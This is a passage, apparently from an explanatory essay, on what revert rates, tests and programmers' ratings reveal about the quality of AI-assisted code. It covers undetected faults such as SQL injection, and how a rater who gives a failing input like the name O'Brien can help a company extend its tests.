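A revert rate of 2% could mean that 4% of changes have a serious fault and developers find and undo half of these, or that 8% have one and developers find and undo only a quarter. When people read less of the code, the share of faults they find could well fall as the share of faulty changes rises.

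A flat revert rate is still good evidence against a large increase in plainly broken code, because such code crashes and developers quickly undo it. He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts wouldn't reveal an SQL injection vulnerability that nobody has exploited, or code that works but is difficult to change. The research that He and colleagues review is mixed on whether AI-written code is harder to change. Some studies found that it adds complexity and future maintenance work, but a controlled experiment found that later developers had no more trouble changing code that people had written with AI than code written without it.

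The company's AI reviewers may have caught some of the faults that people no longer looked for. He and colleagues didn't measure how many, and they note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such reviewers.

### When a programmer's rating adds to the tests

Once code has passed its tests, a rating adds information only if the rater approves sound code more often than flawed code that also passed, so a programmer who approves everything that passed adds no information.

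The administrator's thumbs-up added no information either, because she had seen only that the function worked for Ana and Ben. Most ratings that people give as soon as the code runs probably add just as little, as do many quick approvals by overloaded reviewers. A programmer who knows about SQL injection could add some information by reading the query for a few seconds. Someone who had to modify the function a month later could say whether it was easy to change, which the tests and a first reading would show less well.

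The administrator can also contribute knowledge that no programmer has, because what the function should return for an empty list depends on what the school wants. She might prefer an error message if an empty list always means that somebody made a mistake, or a blank if some classes have no students yet. If she says which she wants, a programmer can write a test for it.

Companies can make programmers' ratings more useful by asking for a reason and an input that makes the code fail. "I don't like this" is hard to verify, but if a rater reports that a function crashes on the name O'Brien, anyone can run it and check. The company can then add that name to its tests, which will catch the same failure in later versions even if nobody reads the code.
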